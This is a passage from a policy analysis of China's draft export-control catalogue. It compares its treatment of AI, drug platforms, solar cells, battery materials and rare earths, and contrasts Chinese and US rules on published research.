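Even in biomedicine, using ownership to draw the boundary is recent. The ministries' December 2022 draft would have added human gene editing, the widely used editing tool CRISPR and synthetic biology to the catalogue, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Eyes New Export Controls for Life Sciences Technologies*. Greenberg Traurig, another US law firm, saw that draft as extending government oversight of the life sciences.

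Those entries named techniques, and licensing a technique abroad normally counts as exporting it, so an ordinary licence for a CRISPR-based therapy could have come under the controls. Arnold & Porter warned that the controls could substantially affect biopharmaceutical companies using the listed technologies.

In 2026 the ministries instead named the kind of deal they wanted to stop. For example, a company that uses CRISPR to edit a patient's blood cells could license its whole platform abroad, provided it kept ownership. The catalogue's existing ban on exporting human gene-editing technology would remain, but its control point covers only certain editing of embryos, eggs and sperm. The new approach avoids much of the disruption that the 2022 draft threatened, which suggests that the ministries learned from the response to that draft, though they have not said so publicly.

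### Selling the result but not the method

According to Xinhuanet, the spokesperson said the main test for AI is whether restricted technology moves from China to a recipient abroad. A foreign customer can send questions to a model on a server in China and receive answers without receiving the model. The spokesperson said the controls do not cover this kind of use or access through apps and websites.

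The closest equivalent in biomedicine is contract research, in which a Chinese laboratory applies its platform to a client's problem and sends back the results. In solar, a factory in China uses its process and ships the panels. In all three fields, a Chinese company can usually keep a technology at home and sell what the technology produces. This principle is broader and looser than "control the root", and it fits more of the draft.

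The AI rules do not follow this principle perfectly. The spokesperson also excluded lightweight models that run on a user's own device, even though a copy of the model leaves China in that case. The ministries may consider such small models unimportant, or they may not want to obstruct sales of phones and other devices that contain them.

Pathogens are a clearer exception. Technology for enhancing a pathogen is dangerous whoever owns it, and the resulting organism can be too. The current catalogue already restricts the export of hazardous strains, so a Chinese laboratory could not freely ship the engineered organism to a client abroad while keeping its method at home.

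Some of the AI bans are more like the pathogen entry than like the drug platform bans. Global Times reports that the ministries would ban exports of core technology for models trained on key sensitive state data, and for AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. These entries, like the ban on technology for generating malicious code, concern harm to the state or the public, so a rule about industrial roots and fruit does not explain them.

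The Huxiu commentary connects AI and medicine differently, arguing that AI is making platforms and data more valuable than individual drugs, so it was natural for the ministries to list both fields together. Drug research may well be heading that way, but the spokesperson did not give this as a reason. The argument also does not cover solar, which makes up 12 of the 17 entries outside AI.

### Does publishing a technology free it from control?

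MOFCOM's announcement exempts published technology only in the field of AI, and the spokesperson's answers contain no exemption for biomedicine or solar. The annex could contain one, but Yicai Global, Zou and Eastmoney, which all describe parts of the draft's detailed scope, mention none.

The omission could mean that the ministries want to control published biomedical and solar technology, since a lawyer could argue that they exempted one field and deliberately left out the others. But the technology regulations count only transfers through trade, investment or cooperation as exports, and publishing an article openly is not obviously any of these. Biologists and solar researchers might therefore need no exemption, and the ministries might have included the sentence on AI to reassure companies that regularly release their models.

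A simple oversight is less likely because MOFCOM's October 2025 decision on rare-earth technology exempts technology that is in the public domain, in basic scientific research or needed for ordinary patent applications. The same MOFCOM bureau is running the consultation on the catalogue, so it had suitable wording available but used something similar only for AI.

An exemption would also affect the two fields differently. A company has to disclose its invention to get a patent, so public documents already describe much of the technology in a drug platform. The platform ban concerns who owns the rights to that technology. If the ministries exempted all published technology, companies could argue that they were free to sell the patents, and the ban would lose much of its force. An exemption would therefore have to cover the published knowledge but not the sale of patents.

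For solar, an exemption would weaken the controls only slightly, because researchers can publish the structure and efficiency of a record cell without revealing the settings a factory needs to make millions of them. Chinese scientists regularly publish work on cells above the draft's 23% threshold, and an explicit exemption would make clear that they can continue.

Pathogens are the hardest case because a published method can help someone do harm. If publication made a method exempt, a laboratory could escape the ban by publishing it. The Dutch government faced this problem in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It granted the licence, and the journal *Science* published the work. China could exempt methods already in print and still require officials to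 review new ones.

The AI rules do not cover technology that is already public. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports eligible for an automatic licence, so a company would need one to release a restricted technology as open source. The ministries therefore treat at least some publication of AI technology as an export. If they took the same view of biomedicine, a university might need a licence before it published a new method of finding drug targets. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson suggests that they plan to require this.

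American export controls treat published research more uniformly. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use goods and technology, generally do not apply to information available to the public without restrictions. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Under these rules, a scientist can send an unpublished manuscript to a journal.

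The exclusion covers most fields, with narrow exceptions such as some encryption software. It applies to information, not physical items, so a scientist who may publish a method can still need a licence to ship a virus sample or a machine. The Chinese draft might also allow most solar papers to be published without a licence. But an American researcher can rely on a general rule, while a Chinese solar researcher would have to rely on the definition of an export.

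### Batteries: the model for the solar rules

The solar entries closely resemble the battery entries that the ministries added to the catalogue in July 2025. Both identify an advanced process partly by the quality of what it produces. For example, the final 2025 text restricts technology for making lithium iron phosphate if the powder reaches a stated density, stores at least 160 milliamp-hours per gram and loses no more than 3% of its charge in the first cycle. A process whose powder fails any of these conditions is not restricted.

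According to the explanation Geopolitechs translated, the ministries had no separate rule in July 2025 for companies that licensed this technology but kept ownership of it. MOFCOM promised only to simplify the procedures. The solar rules continue that approach, but the exemption for drug platforms departs from it.

The battery thresholds also changed between the January 2025 draft and the final text:

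| Technology | Condition | Draft | Final text | Effect on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate | Density of at least 2.58 g/cm³ | When pressed at 300 MPa | When pressed at 220 MPa | Narrower |
| Lithium manganese iron phosphate | Efficiency in the first cycle | At least 90% | At least 95% | Narrower |
| Lithium manganese iron phosphate | Capacity kept during faster discharge | At least 97% and 95% at two speeds | No condition | Wider |
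| Iron phosphate, a raw material | Density after tapping | Above 2.1 g/cm³ | Above 1.2 g/cm³ | Wider |

Powder compacts less at lower pressure, so fewer kinds of lithium iron phosphate meet the final condition. But the much lower density limit for iron phosphate brings more processes under control. Consultation can therefore tighten a rule as well as relax it, so solar companies cannot assume that a change to their thresholds will help them.

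### Rare earths: controlling the products too

MOFCOM's rare-earth controls of October 2025 covered the whole supply chain, from raw materials through mining and manufacturing technology to equipment and downstream products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. They are a strong counterexample to the idea that China controls technology but not products.

According to Geopolitechs, the controls would also have applied from 1 December 2025 to goods made outside China, if the goods contained specified amounts of Chinese rare earths or their makers used Chinese rare-earth technology. A European magnet factory that used a Chinese process could have needed China's permission to export its magnets. The solar draft has no such reported rule, so a European factory that lawfully acquired a Chinese cell process could sell its panels anywhere without asking MOFCOM.

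MOFCOM also explained the 2025 measures and the 2026 draft differently. It presented the 2025 measures partly as a response to the United States expanding its export controls on 29 September, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). MOFCOM called the 2026 draft routine. After trade talks with the United States, it suspended several of the 2025 measures, including the rare-earth rules, until 10 November 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers. MOFCOM imposed and suspended those controls within a month, whereas a revision of the catalogue normally goes through public consultation.

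China gains immediate bargaining power by withholding rare earths because foreign manufacturers cannot quickly replace them. Withholding ordinary solar panels would hurt Chinese manufacturers that already have too much capacity and are losing money. China therefore has a practical reason to control exports of rare-earth products but not of ordinary panels, even if it considers both industries strategic.

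China may later restrict exports of some solar products. The October 2025 measures also covered lithium batteries, less than three months after the ministries added battery-material technology to the catalogue. MOFCOM controlled the batteries under the Export Control Law, so it did not have to add goods to the catalogue. It could do the same with solar cells for satellites, where the security argument is stronger than for rooftop panels.

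MOFCOM said the July 2025 revision was meant to protect "national economic security and development interests". Duan, Lu and colleagues described the 2023 revision in nearly the same words. The ministries thus have an established reason to consider an industry's commercial needs when deciding what to control, and those needs differ between drugs and solar panels.

The boundaries may also differ because the ministries negotiated them separately for each industry. They prepared the draft with the authorities responsible for each industry and consulted leading companies in each. Drug companies had strong reasons to ask for freedom to license, while solar cell makers could benefit from limits on foreign factories. It is not possible to tell from the draft alone whether the ministries negotiated the boundaries separately or followed a common strategy.

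It also cannot show how long the exemption for drug platforms will last. If Chinese companies could pay for their own global trials and sell their drugs abroad, they would depend less on foreign partners. The ministries would then have less reason to let them license whole platforms, and could start to treat cell therapy processes the way they now propose to treat advanced solar processes.
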